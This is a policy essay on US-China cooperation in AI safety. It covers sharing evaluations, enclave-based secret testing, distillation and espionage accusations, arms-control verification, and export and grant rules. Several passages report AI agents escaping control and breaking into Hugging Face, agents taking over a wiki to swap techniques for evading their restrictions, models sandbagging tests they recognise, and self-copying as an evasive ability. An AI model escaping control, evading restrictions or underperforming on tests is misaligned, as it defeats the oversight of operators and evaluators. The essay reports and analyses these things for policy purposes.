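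Guest and Williams also distinguish offensive abilities, such as designing a weapon or attacking a network, from evasive abilities, which help an AI system escape human control, for example by copying itself to another computer. They advise sharing tests of evasion rather than offence, because testers often have to strengthen an ability to measure it, and a rival has less use for an AI system that escapes its own operators. They admit that such tests may also teach a developer to build better agents. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, which ended in the break-in at Hugging Face, showed that the two kinds of ability are closely related, so a government that shares a good test of escape may also be sharing part of a test of hacking.

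Research on protecting model parameters from theft is easier to separate into what can be shared and what can't. Modern cryptographers assume that an enemy will learn how a cipher works, and keep only the key secret. Rivals can therefore develop encryption standards together, as countries have done through international standards bodies. Bucknall and colleagues propose doing the same for the protection of model parameters, including ways for an outsider to confirm that a company's protection is adequate without seeing the parameters. Each company would still have to keep the details of its defences private, as Guest and Williams also note, such as which employees have access and which alarms cover which machines. A government might also hesitate to cooperate because better security at a rival's laboratories would keep out its own spies.

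Safeguards for open-weight models may be a better subject than any of these, especially the Singapore contributors' goal of permanently removing dangerous knowledge. The work removes a capability from a model, and researchers can practise on harmless knowledge, such as the plots of certain novels. Brookings describes the security of open models as an unsolved problem that would benefit from collaboration. China leads in open models, so American researchers might well learn as much as they teach. The sensitive part is the list of what to remove, which each country could keep to itself.

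Methods that block misuse can also be used for censorship, a risk outside the four in the framework. A filter that recognises questions about nerve agents can be retrained to recognise questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre. China requires chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Guest and Williams advise asking what a partner would count as misuse before sharing such a technique. Chinese companies already filter political content effectively, so the extra harm may be small, but an American university might still not want to contribute.

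### Splitting a test of biological-weapons risk

American and Chinese experts say they want to work together on the threat of biological weapons, but neither side would show the other its test questions on the subject. According to NTI, experts from both countries met in Beijing in November 2025, and the meeting led to a joint statement with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association. The *NTI CACDA Joint Statement 2026* calls for joint international efforts to assess new biological risks, including those from combining AI with the life sciences. The need for this work is growing because, according to the Singapore Consensus, several developers can no longer rule out a "high" risk that their models would help someone make a biological weapon.

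The United States and China could share a test's method without sharing its dangerous content. The design below combines pieces that others have proposed or tried, but American and Chinese institutes have not announced a test like it.

The two sides would begin by agreeing openly on what to measure. The usual measure is uplift, or how much more an amateur can achieve with a model than with an internet search alone. They would settle how many people to recruit, how long to give them, how to keep graders from knowing who used the model, and how much uplift is too much. In a hypothetical example, amateurs get 20% of the steps in a laboratory plan right with the internet alone and 35% with the model, an uplift of 15 percentage points. If the agreed bands are below 10 points, 10 to 25, and above 25, the model falls in the middle band.

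Next, both institutes would rehearse on a harmless topic, such as growing baker's yeast, by putting the same questions to the same open-weight model. If American graders scored its answers at 60% and Chinese graders scored the same answers at 40%, the institutes would have to correct the marking scheme before comparing results on dangerous topics. They could publish everything up to this point.

Each country's specialists would then write their own questions about dangerous pathogens, test their own country's models in private, and tell the other side only the band. Singer (2026) draws much the same line in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*. He thinks the two governments can discuss how to organise the teams that try to make a model misbehave, but should not share the prompts those teams use to extract sensitive data or specialist knowledge of biology.

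| Part of the test | Who sees it |
|---|---|
| Study design, marking rules and risk bands | Everyone |
| Harmless practice questions and their results | Everyone |
| Dangerous questions and the marking key | The side that wrote them |
| Prompts that draw out a model's full ability | The side that devised them |
| The model's replies to dangerous questions | The side that runs the test |
| The final band | Both sides |

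Because the questions differ, an American "middle" may not mean quite the same as a Chinese one. More seriously, neither side can check the other's report, so a government that wanted to protect a favoured company could write easy questions and announce a low band.

To close that gap, one side would have to test the other side's secret model with its own secret questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) observes that most proposals for outside testing protect only the company's model and let the company see the test. Engineers can now protect both with a secure enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it.

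Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe a trial by the British AI safety institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The test ran in under two hours, but both "secrets" were public stand-ins, an old model called GPT-2 and some biology questions from the internet. In November 2026 Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, reported a test with real secrets. The model was Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The questions, some of them about chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, came from a reserve that the industry group MLCommons had never shown to any model. The procedure works like this:

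1. One side rents the enclave and loads it with software that both sides trust.
2. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of that software. Each side compares the fingerprint with the one it expected before sending anything.
3. One side sends its model and the other its questions, both encrypted, and each approves the code that the other wants to run.
4. If a company hides some of its code, a program checks that the hidden lines use only permitted operations, none of which can send data out.
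5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down, which destroys its encryption keys.

The encryption slows the computer by less than 5%. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing, and both would take far longer between the United States and China.

Rivals would have to change the procedure. In the Google test, staff of the auditing institute AVERI decrypted the model's replies and graded them. If Chinese testers did the same with an American model, they would learn any biology in the replies that they didn't already know. The replies would therefore have to stay inside the enclave, and a program would have to grade them, probably less reliably than a specialist.

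The score can also leak information about the questions. A test of 200 questions marked right or wrong has 201 possible totals, and a dishonest model owner could use them as a code. The owner could alter the model to answer correctly if the questions mention smallpox and wrongly if they do not, then learn from the total whether they do. Reporting only which of three bands the score falls in would allow just three messages per test, but repeated tests could still reveal more, so the two sides would also have to limit the number of tests.

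An enclave's protection fails if the chip's maker and the company that runs the computer work together against a user. In the Google test, the chips came from Intel and Nvidia, the computer belonged to Google, and Google's own services signed and checked the report on what the enclave was running. AVERI also agreed to go ahead although it could not inspect all of Google's code. A Chinese institute would have to trust three American companies, and an American institute would have the same worry about Huawei and Alibaba. The two institutes might do better with an isolated computer in a third country that engineers from both sides inspect beforehand and destroy afterwards, much as the United States and the Soviet Union relied on fences and searches in Nevada in 1988.

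The owner might also submit a weaker model than the one it uses. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that would prove which model took the test, and *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a public register that would let users check that the model they are talking to has been tested. Neither proposal would stop a model that recognises a test from deliberately doing badly, a problem the Singapore contributors list as unsolved.

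Even if all of this worked, China would gain more than the United States. American testers can already download China's leading open-weight models and test them in private, as they did with Kimi K3. A sealed test would mainly let China measure American models that it cannot download. Brookings wants Chinese access to American models kept off the agenda, and Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos. The objection to access is weaker for a sealed test, which gives only a score, but Washington would still be telling a rival how dangerous the best American models are. The version in which each side tests its own models is much more likely to happen.

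### What the ratings leave out

Bucknall and colleagues say they did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation. Their table is a rough guide to C, the leader's loss from what the rival gains, and does not estimate how many accidents the shared work would prevent. An area can score "minimal" on every risk and still offer too little benefit to justify cooperating. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) consider the benefits in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. They ask whether safety, like a stable climate, benefits everyone once someone has paid for it, but they do not rank research areas.

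*How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* reports a small poll by Kimmel that comes closest to ranking topics by benefit. Seven former American officials and six people from track 2 talks or AI safety rated the value and chance of progress of twelve topics for a government dialogue. Chemical, biological and nuclear threats, biosecurity controls on models, terrorists and other non-state actors, and nuclear risk scored best overall. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk and the use of AI to repair flaws in open-source software. Thirteen people, many of them Kimmel's own contacts, are too few to settle the ranking, but their priorities include the subjects on which tests expose the most. If they are right, a government that kept to the safest areas in the table would miss much of the benefit, which is the best reason to put effort into split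 tests.

The ratings are also a matter of judgement. Bucknall and colleagues give reasons for each, but they do not define "minimal" or "moderate" or estimate any probabilities, and nobody appears to have checked the ratings against what past joint projects leaked. None of the 22 researchers works for a Chinese organisation. A Chinese panel might well rate verification as riskier, because a check on computing power would show Washington how many advanced chips China has and perhaps how it got them. Asking American and Chinese experts to fill in the same table separately would cost little, and their disagreements would be the most useful result.

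Later texts have used the framework more than they have tested it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) used it to define "areas of mutual interest" as research that it would be in developers' own interest to share widely. The 2026 edition changed this to research on which collaboration carries "minimal downside risks", and compared it to the way Boeing and Airbus share safety information. Both editions cite Bucknall and colleagues for the view that these areas include certain risk evaluations. The limit to "certain" evaluations is important because the framework rates evaluations as one of the two harder areas. Brookings goes further by proposing that the two governments exchange techniques for aligning and controlling models, the kind of work most likely to make a rival's systems more useful.

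Much of this knowledge may be public already. A column in Jewish World Review cites a count by the research group Concordia AI showing that China's monthly output of frontier AI safety papers rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. Singer reports that Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called its results similar to his company's. An American who explained the basics of such testing to that lab would give away very little, but wouldn't make anyone much safer. The knowledge that could still change what a rival does is mostly unpublished, such as failed tests, prompts that worked, and dangers found in unreleased models. Companies and governments also guard this knowledge most closely.

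## Can a rival be trusted to keep its side?

American companies guard their unpublished safety knowledge partly because they believe Chinese competitors already steal from them. Opponents of cooperation usually raise theft first, then argue that Chinese experts answer to the state, that China would cheat on an agreement, and that it uses talks to win concessions. Evidence supports parts of this case, but it counts against some kinds of cooperation much more than others.

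### What Chinese companies have taken

Most of the recent accusations concern distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, points out that the technique is ordinary and that Google uses it to turn its large Gemini models into cheaper ones. To distil a competitor's model, a company opens many accounts, asks questions in bulk and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic reported in early 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had done this with more than 24,000 accounts and over 16 million exchanges. Anthropic's terms of use forbid customers to build competing products this way, so the immediate offence is breach of contract.

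On 8 September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the charge official in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had named, and listed American models they say the companies copied. They also described a grey market of resellers, called "transfer stations", that disguise where requests come from. The agencies say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker charge than ordering them.

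Nobody has shown publicly how much the companies gained from distillation. The agencies call it the "critical core" of the companies' development. Toner, who runs a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, had told senators in April that it was probably not the main reason Chinese companies keep up. An Anthropic official quoted in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* called the gains "substantial" but could not quantify them precisely. The agencies may have secret evidence, but the dates in their public account don't match. They say DeepSeek's copying took place between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet their list of models includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025.

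The agencies also allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Moonshot credits its own design for K3's abilities. Khalid (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*, finds the allegation hard to believe, because Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Two weeks is too short to build so large a model, but it could be enough for a last round of training on Fable 5's answers.

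China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson describes distillation as a common, neutral technique and says some American companies have distilled Chinese models. This defends the practice more than it denies that the six companies did it. A foreign ministry spokesperson also rejected the charges, although she said she had not read the reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

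The evidence of old-fashioned theft is firmer, because some of it has led to a conviction. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google employee, of taking large amounts of confidential material, much of it about the company's AI chips. Toner describes this as the first AI-related conviction under the Economic Espionage Act. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group with suspected links to the Chinese state had used Claude to automate spying on about 30 organisations. A Lawfare article accuses China of 20 years of "pillaging intellectual property from advanced economies".

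None of these cases involved a joint safety project. The culprits used commercial accounts and an employee's access, which would still exist if all joint research stopped. Toner also finds little overlap between trade secrets and the information outsiders need to judge a model's safety, such as test results and a company's reasons for thinking the risks acceptable. But she was arguing for disclosure inside the United States, and she thinks results on weapons and hacking are best shared only with the government. The record of theft is a good reason to keep Chinese partners away from unreleased models and company networks, but not to refuse to discuss published work with them.

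### Are Chinese experts independent?

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand that help. The law also requires the agencies to respect people's lawful rights, and lawyers disagree about how broadly its general duties apply, especially to Chinese citizens abroad. But a scientist in Beijing who refused a request could not count on an independent court to protect her. Jennifer Ewbank, a former deputy director of the CIA, raises the same concern about Chinese companies in The Cipher Brief's *China's DeepSeek Breakthrough and What It Means for National Security*.

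The Communist Party also oversees the universities. By law, the president of a public university works under its party committee, which has a say in senior appointments and supervises political education. Academics usually need permission to travel abroad for work. Under a national strategy called military-civil fusion, the government encourages civilian laboratories and companies to share technology with the armed forces. Some universities already do a lot of weapons research, including seven that belong to the industry ministry and have long-standing ties to arms manufacturers.

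These facts show what the Chinese state can demand of a scientist, but not that it has demanded anything of a particular one. The intelligence law binds both honest statisticians and spies, so it cannot help anyone tell them apart. A scientist's employer, funding, earlier co-authors and requests are better evidence. If she works at one of the seven universities and wants details of an unreleased model, a company should refuse. If she works at a hospital and wants to compare published methods for spotting false medical answers, the law adds very little to the risk.

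A Chinese expert may also not be free to say what she thinks. She is unlikely to criticise her government's policy at an international meeting, so foreigners learn little about her own views when she supports it. They learn more when she supports something that would disadvantage China, such as the London statement's checks on open-weight models.

A lack of independence can make an expert more useful. For getting a warning to Chinese officials, someone who advises them is a better contact than a dissident. The Soviet scientists at Pugwash were not independent either, and Khrushchev took up their joint proposal for sealed seismometers within months.

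American experts have government ties too. Khalid cites a report from June that the National Security Agency was preparing Anthropic's Mythos for offensive cyber operations, with about half a dozen company engineers working there. US intelligence agencies can also compel some companies to hand over data. But an American company can resist openly. Anthropic refused terms the Pentagon wanted and then fought it in court, which a Chinese company would be very unlikely to do.

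A foreign researcher should assume that the Chinese state can obtain anything she tells a Chinese colleague. This rules out sharing secrets, even with a friend of many years, but still allows almost all of the work that scientists already publish.

### Would China cheat?

Governments do break security agreements. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 2015 Xi Jinping promised President Barack Obama that China would not hack companies to steal commercial secrets, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking that promise. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), a hawkish American think tank, argues that Washington makes matters worse by ignoring violations to keep negotiations going. Trachtenberg (2025), writing for the same institute in *Why Arms Control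 Must Fail*, goes further: he thinks meaningful agreements are impossible between a country that wants to preserve the international order and rivals that want to change it.

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman think this explanation is incomplete in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). If inspectors could see everything, they would catch cheating at once, and the other state could respond as it would have without an agreement. Both sides would save the cost of an arms race, and neither would have to trust the other. They argue that the usual obstacle is that inspectors also see things they did not come to check, and their government can use what they learn in a war or an arms race.

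In their model, one state might arm and another wants to make sure that it doesn't. Let τ be the chance that monitoring detects an attempt to arm. To deter cheating, τ has to reach some minimum, τ_min, which rises with the temptation to cheat. But a higher τ requires more openness, and above some maximum, τ_max, the monitoring state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the agreement. A deal that depends on inspections is possible only if

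τ_min ≤ τ_max

Suppose cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 70%, but inspections that raise the chance above 50% would endanger the inspected state. No level of inspection would then satisfy both states. They would need a less revealing kind of inspection or a limit that is less tempting to break. If satellites and spies alone could provide a 70% chance of detection, the states would not need inspectors.

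Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which take years to build and are hard to hide. They failed to limit aircraft and armies, because checking those limits would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how few weapons it had, which its First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The two sides reached a treaty in 1987 after the Americans designed a narrower check at one factory, using a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

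The most troubling case is Iraq, where Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Washington took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam was mainly protecting himself. The office responsible for concealing the weapons also ran his personal security, the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams. A state's refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence that it is cheating, and this applies to AI agreements too.

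The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure does not show how much of the spending better inspections would have prevented. Coe and Vaynman also chose the cases themselves. Still, the trade-off explains why some limits between the same hostile states succeeded and others failed, which Trachtenberg's argument about opposed aims cannot explain.

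### What an inspector would learn in a data centre

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this trade-off to a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computing. Each could keep developing AI without taking the other by surprise. The table combines Daley's list of what monitoring might reveal with a warning from Bucknall and colleagues that inspectors could learn about a site's hardware and security systems.

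| What the inspector checks | What it proves | What else it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | The most computing the site could do | The size of the country's stock of advanced chips |
| Connections between the chips | Whether they could all work on one run | Bottlenecks that limit the site |
| Use of chips and power over time | Whether a large undeclared run took place | How fast the country could mobilise computing in a crisis |
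| The training job | Whether it matches the declaration | How the laboratory trains its models |
| The building | Whether it contains undeclared machines | Guards, alarms and weak points |

China's position would resemble Britain's in the 1930s, because a full count could expose a shortage of advanced chips. The United States has more to lose in the fourth row, since its companies have the more valuable methods. Both countries would worry about buildings where soldiers and civilians use the same machines. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres apart from military sites and other computing, so that an inspector would have less to discover. A government could do this fairly cheaply for new sites, but separating existing ones would be much harder.

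Inspectors can visit only the sites they know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on a single study for its estimate that outsiders can detect a facility with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Nobody has established how much smaller a site could be and still be found. If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a hidden site of that size would need about ten months for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The largest runs already use several times as many operations, so one such site could not keep up with the leading companies, but it could still improve a copied or stolen model.

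*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) calls secret data centres the hardest problem and suggests that whistleblowers and ordinary spying would be the best ways to find them. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful. He thinks that, with enough preparation, checking an AI agreement need be no harder than the nuclear checks governments have already managed. Governments would need ways to examine chips without exposing private data, and a basic inspection system they could expand quickly once they had the political will.

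Daley warns that better technology could also make agreement harder. Software that finds more violations in a data centre's records can also extract more secrets from them. The inspected state may then hand over less data, which leaves the other side less sure of its compliance and leads it to ask for more. Inspectors also have to detect a forbidden training run early, because once its owner has copied the finished model, they can report the violation but not undo it.

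The risk of cheating is a serious objection to an agreement that limits AI development or requires governments to declare it. It matters little for a joint paper about detecting strange behaviour in a model, because neither side has made a promise it could secretly break.

### Talks as a way to win concessions

Sceptics also suspect that China wants safety talks to loosen American chip controls or slow American developers. If so, China would be seeking advantage through negotiation, as the United States has done. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes advantage as one of three aims of arms control, alongside disarmament and stability, and shows that the Nixon administration pursued all three in its 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

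China has gained little from discussing AI with the United States so far. The United States refused to negotiate over chip controls in September and tightened them in November, and Ng reports that the dispute was still unresolved after the Shenzhen meeting. The three agencies published their distillation charges about two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington. The United States relaxed one control in December 2025, when it let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in return for 25% of the proceeds, but that was five months before Trump and Xi discussed an AI dialogue in Beijing. Khalid notes that China then told its customs officers not to admit the chips.

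Unannounced concessions are harder to rule out. Before the Beijing summit in May, Lawfare noted that a dispute over chips could upset the meeting, and American officials may sometimes quietly delay a measure to avoid such a dispute. A government worried about this could decide its chip policy separately and refuse to discuss it in safety talks, as *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) recommends.

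There is even less evidence that the talks are slowing American companies. Neither country's account of the September agreement includes a limit on development. Some of the best-known calls for a slowdown come from American developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist.

### The view from Beijing

Chinese officials suspect the United States of much the same thing. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, warned before the September talks that they could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. George Chen of The Asia Group told Lim and Kok that China sees a "zero sum" American mindset as the main problem.

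The suspicion has some basis. Amodei's September essay combined a safety slowdown with continued limits on China's access to chips. The three agencies also advised American companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect a customer of distillation. The advice makes commercial sense, but it complicates joint safety work. If a Chinese tester gets strange answers from an American model, she cannot tell whether the model is unreliable or the company is deceiving her.

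China also has reasons to doubt American promises. Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety on his first day back in office and then let the Geneva talks lapse. In 2018 he withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement with Iran, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. The CIA used inspection teams in Iraq to spy, and a Chinese security official would expect the same from Americans in a data centre.

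None of this proves that China would cooperate if Washington treated it better. China may want both American methods and the freedom to ignore American rules. But when the same American officials offer safety talks and new restrictions in the same week, their Chinese counterparts cannot easily tell whether the talks are meant to advance cooperation or the restrictions.

### Safety rules at home

A partner that does no safety work has little to offer. Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. A 2024 technical standard calls for developers to test their systems with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. Most of the risks concern content, such as subversion, discrimination and false information, and few relate closely to weapons or loss of control.

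Thorbecke cites Concordia AI's finding that, as agents have spread, Chinese concern has shifted from what AI systems can say to what they can do. But Concordia also found that only five of the ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results with any release in the past year.

The United States has less national regulation. It had no federal framework for AI when Toner testified in April, and the pre-release testing in Trump's June order is voluntary. A California law that took effect in January requires the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have published their own safety policies, but Toner complains that companies largely decide which results to release, when and in what form.

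American companies have also had some alarming accidents. Months before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki and posted on it about 18,000 times, according to Khalid. They exchanged techniques for getting around their restrictions.

Neither government is in a good position to lecture the other. American developers seem to be ahead in testing for dangerous abilities, although nobody has counted their published results the way Concordia counted China's. China requires checks before release and could extend them to cover weapons and loss of control. Its weaker developers probably have the most to gain from American methods and the least to teach in return. It is uncertain whether they would use what they learned, since developers that publish no test results may still be testing.

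### Cooperation that does not depend on trust

The trust a project needs depends on what happens if the partner cheats. Let q be the chance that it keeps its side, G the gain if it does, and L the loss if it does not. Joining is worthwhile if

q > L / (G + L)

The following figures are invented. A system for warning of AI incidents might bring a gain of 10, while a false warning would waste some analysts' time, a loss of 0.5. The system is worth having even if there is only a 5% chance that the partner is honest. A mutual limit on training might also bring a gain of 10, but a state that kept to the limit while its rival broke it could fall badly behind, a loss of 40. The limit is worth accepting only if the state is at least 80% sure that its rival will comply.

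Inspections that caught nine in ten violations early enough to prevent the damage would cut the expected loss from cheating to 4 and the required confidence to 29%. But if the inspections themselves exposed secrets worth 5, whether or not the rival cheated, the required confidence would rise to 64%, which illustrates Coe and Vaynman's trade-off.

| Form of cooperation | What a dishonest partner could do | Trust needed |
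|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety methods | Use them and give nothing back | None |
| Repairing open-source software together | Slip in a flaw, which the other side can look for | Little |
| Warning of incidents | Stay silent or send a false warning | Little, if the recipient checks it |
| Declaring large training runs | Hide one | Some, depending on outside monitoring |
| Exchanging results of secret tests | Report a false result | A good deal |
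| Limiting AI development or military uses | Break the limit and get ahead | A great deal, without inspections |

A state can start with the measures near the top of the table even if it believes every accusation in this debate. It would have to investigate any warning it received and never lower its defences because of one, since an attacker could send a warning as cover. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Thorbecke quotes, expects "self-interest" to drive each country's safety decisions anyway. He argues that leaders who cannot see what the other side is doing about safety will assume it is doing nothing and race harder. Publishing and warning can correct that assumption where it is wrong, but they cannot restrain a government that knows its rival is being careful and still wants to get ahead.

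## What does the law forbid, and what has enforcement cost science?

An American scientist can publish an AI safety paper with almost any colleague in China without permission from export officials, but if a government grant funds her work, she may lose the grant for doing so. Export and sanctions law restricts what she can send and to whom, and violations can bring fines or prison. Funding rules restrict whom she can work with, and during 2026 they became much stricter than export and sanctions law for open research.

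### What export law leaves alone

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations, which cover most civilian technology with possible military uses. BIS's *Part 734* exempts information including published work, university course content, work on technical standards and the results of fundamental research. Fundamental research means basic or applied science whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, a definition the Reagan administration adopted in 1985. Scientists only need to intend to publish, and according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the research counts even if no journal accepts it. Under the 2018 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, scientists may also send a draft they mean to publish to foreign co-authors or conference organisers.

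The exemption covers the results of research, but a note in BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* excludes controlled technology that someone releases in order to do the research. Suppose a Chinese doctoral student in Ohio joins a project on monitoring AI chips, and her professor shows her a manufacturer's confidential designs for controlled equipment. Showing her the designs probably requires a licence, even though they never leave Ohio and her eventual paper needs none. This is called a deemed export, because the law treats giving her the technology as sending it to China. The rule would not apply if she were a permanent resident of the United States.

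A university can also lose the exemption by being too careful. Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory in California, tells its staff that the exemption applies only if they have not accepted a sponsor's veto over publication or limits on team members' citizenship. A university that excluded Chinese students from a project to reassure a sponsor could therefore bring the whole project under export control.

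In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration began to require licences for exporting the parameters of what BIS called "certain advanced closed-weight" models, meaning models whose developers keep the parameters private. The rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which is far beyond any university's budget. That May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not repeal it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found a year later that the rule was still in effect. The law firm Pillsbury warns that exporters still run some risk, because the government has five years to bring a case. The administration that takes office in 2029 could therefore pursue a company that had relied on the announcement.

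Whether an export is legal often depends more on the recipient than on the item. Americans generally need a licence to send anything covered by the export regulations to an organisation on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which has included Beihang University in Beijing since 2001. The Treasury prohibits almost all dealings with the people and organisations on its list of "specially designated nationals". A Treasury regulation lets Americans write and edit publications with Iranian academics, but they still need separate permission to provide most equipment and services to Iran. The United States prohibits nearly all dealings with North Korea.

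### Grants with conditions

The Pentagon keeps a list, known as the section 1286 list, of foreign institutions that it accuses of threatening the security of American research. The defence law for fiscal 2026 bars it from paying a university to do fundamental research with a listed institution or its employees. A Pentagon memo in January extended the ban to 12 other government lists.

The Department of War's *Decision Matrix to Inform Fundamental Research Proposal Mitigation Decisions* (2026) treats planned joint work more strictly than past papers. A scientist may not use a Pentagon grant to work with a listed institution. If she has published with someone there in the past five years, officials must require steps to reduce the risk, chosen case by case, but they should not reject her proposal for the co-authorship alone. An assistant secretary can waive the legal ban on joint work for a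 single grant if doing so would benefit national security.

Most of the institutions in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* are predictable, such as air force academies and missile institutes, but the list also includes Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and the University of Science and Technology of China, which are among China's strongest universities in AI. Peking University and Tsinghua as a whole are absent, though a scientist would have to check the other 12 lists too. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy is listed, and Sun Chenghao, who has explained what an AI incident channel would need to work, is a fellow there. An American can still meet him, because the ban covers only research the Pentagon pays for. But the document also warns that collaborating with anyone at a listed institution may affect a researcher's eligibility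 for federal funding, and a cautious university could easily take that as advice to stay away.

The Pentagon has begun to enforce its policy. A House committee had found about 1,400 Pentagon-funded papers with Chinese partners between June 2023 and June 2025, more than 700 of them linked to China's defence research and industry (Lokmat Times, *Pentagon tightens research security after probe flags China-linked collaborations*). The Pentagon then ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal money (Peck, 2026, *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*). In October it announced the end of more than 80 collaborations, about three for each university (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026, *Moolenaar*).

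The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of America's academic computer science, is also restricting foreign collaboration. It used to weigh the risks and benefits of each foreign partnership. In July 2026 it announced that its money could no longer support work with institutions on the government's restricted lists or with their employees (Quaggin, 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*). *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, describes the ban as covering nearly all Chinese research institutions.

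Under the NSF policy, a project's senior staff may not hold a post at a listed institution or take research money from one during the grant, according to the University of Rochester's *NSF Policy Restricting Collaborations with Certain Foreign Entities*. They and their university must certify compliance when they apply. The law firm Steptoe, in *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks*, warns that a false certification could expose a university to the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses. NSF said the policy would start in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October, but gave no exact date. Grant holders must already disclose foreign financial ties, take research-security training and certify each year that they belong to no "malign" foreign talent programme, according to the Marine Biological Laboratory's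 *NSF Important Notice*.

The lists were an imprecise shortcut. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) points out that Congress and the agencies created them under different laws for different purposes. One covers companies linked to forced labour in Xinjiang, and another covers telecommunications equipment. Being on either list is weak evidence of whether a scientist would misuse a method for detecting deception in AI models. China's Science and Technology Daily (2026), a state newspaper, said in a headline that the NSF ban "risks undermining scientific collaboration".

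### One safety test, then one set of parameters

Suppose computer scientists at an American state university and at Peking University want to find out whether AI models hide their mistakes. They write the test together, run it on an open-weight model and publish everything. Export law does not restrict this, because the model is already public and the results come from fundamental research. They may also exchange drafts freely. If NSF funds the work, the Americans must disclose their foreign ties and make sure that neither Peking University nor the colleagues they work with appear on a restricted list. If the partner were at Shanghai Jiao Tong University instead, export law would still allow the paper, but a Pentagon grant could not fund the work, and soon an NSF grant could not either.

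The two teams then need a model they know to be deceptive, to see whether the test catches it. The Americans train a small one and want to send it to Beijing, but they decide not to publish its parameters because anyone could then copy its deceptive behaviour. As a result, they can no longer rely on the exemption for fundamental research. But most items covered by the export regulations do not need a licence for most civilian recipients, and a small language model probably doesn't either. The Americans could therefore send the file to Peking University, provided that they know of no military use and the university is on no restricted list. They would need a licence to send it to Beihang, and would be unlikely to get one.

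| What the Americans share | Export law | Federal research money |
|---|---|---|
| A published test, with an unlisted university | No licence | Allowed, with disclosure |
| A published test, with a listed university | No licence for the published work | Not from the Pentagon; NSF ban due in fiscal 2027 |
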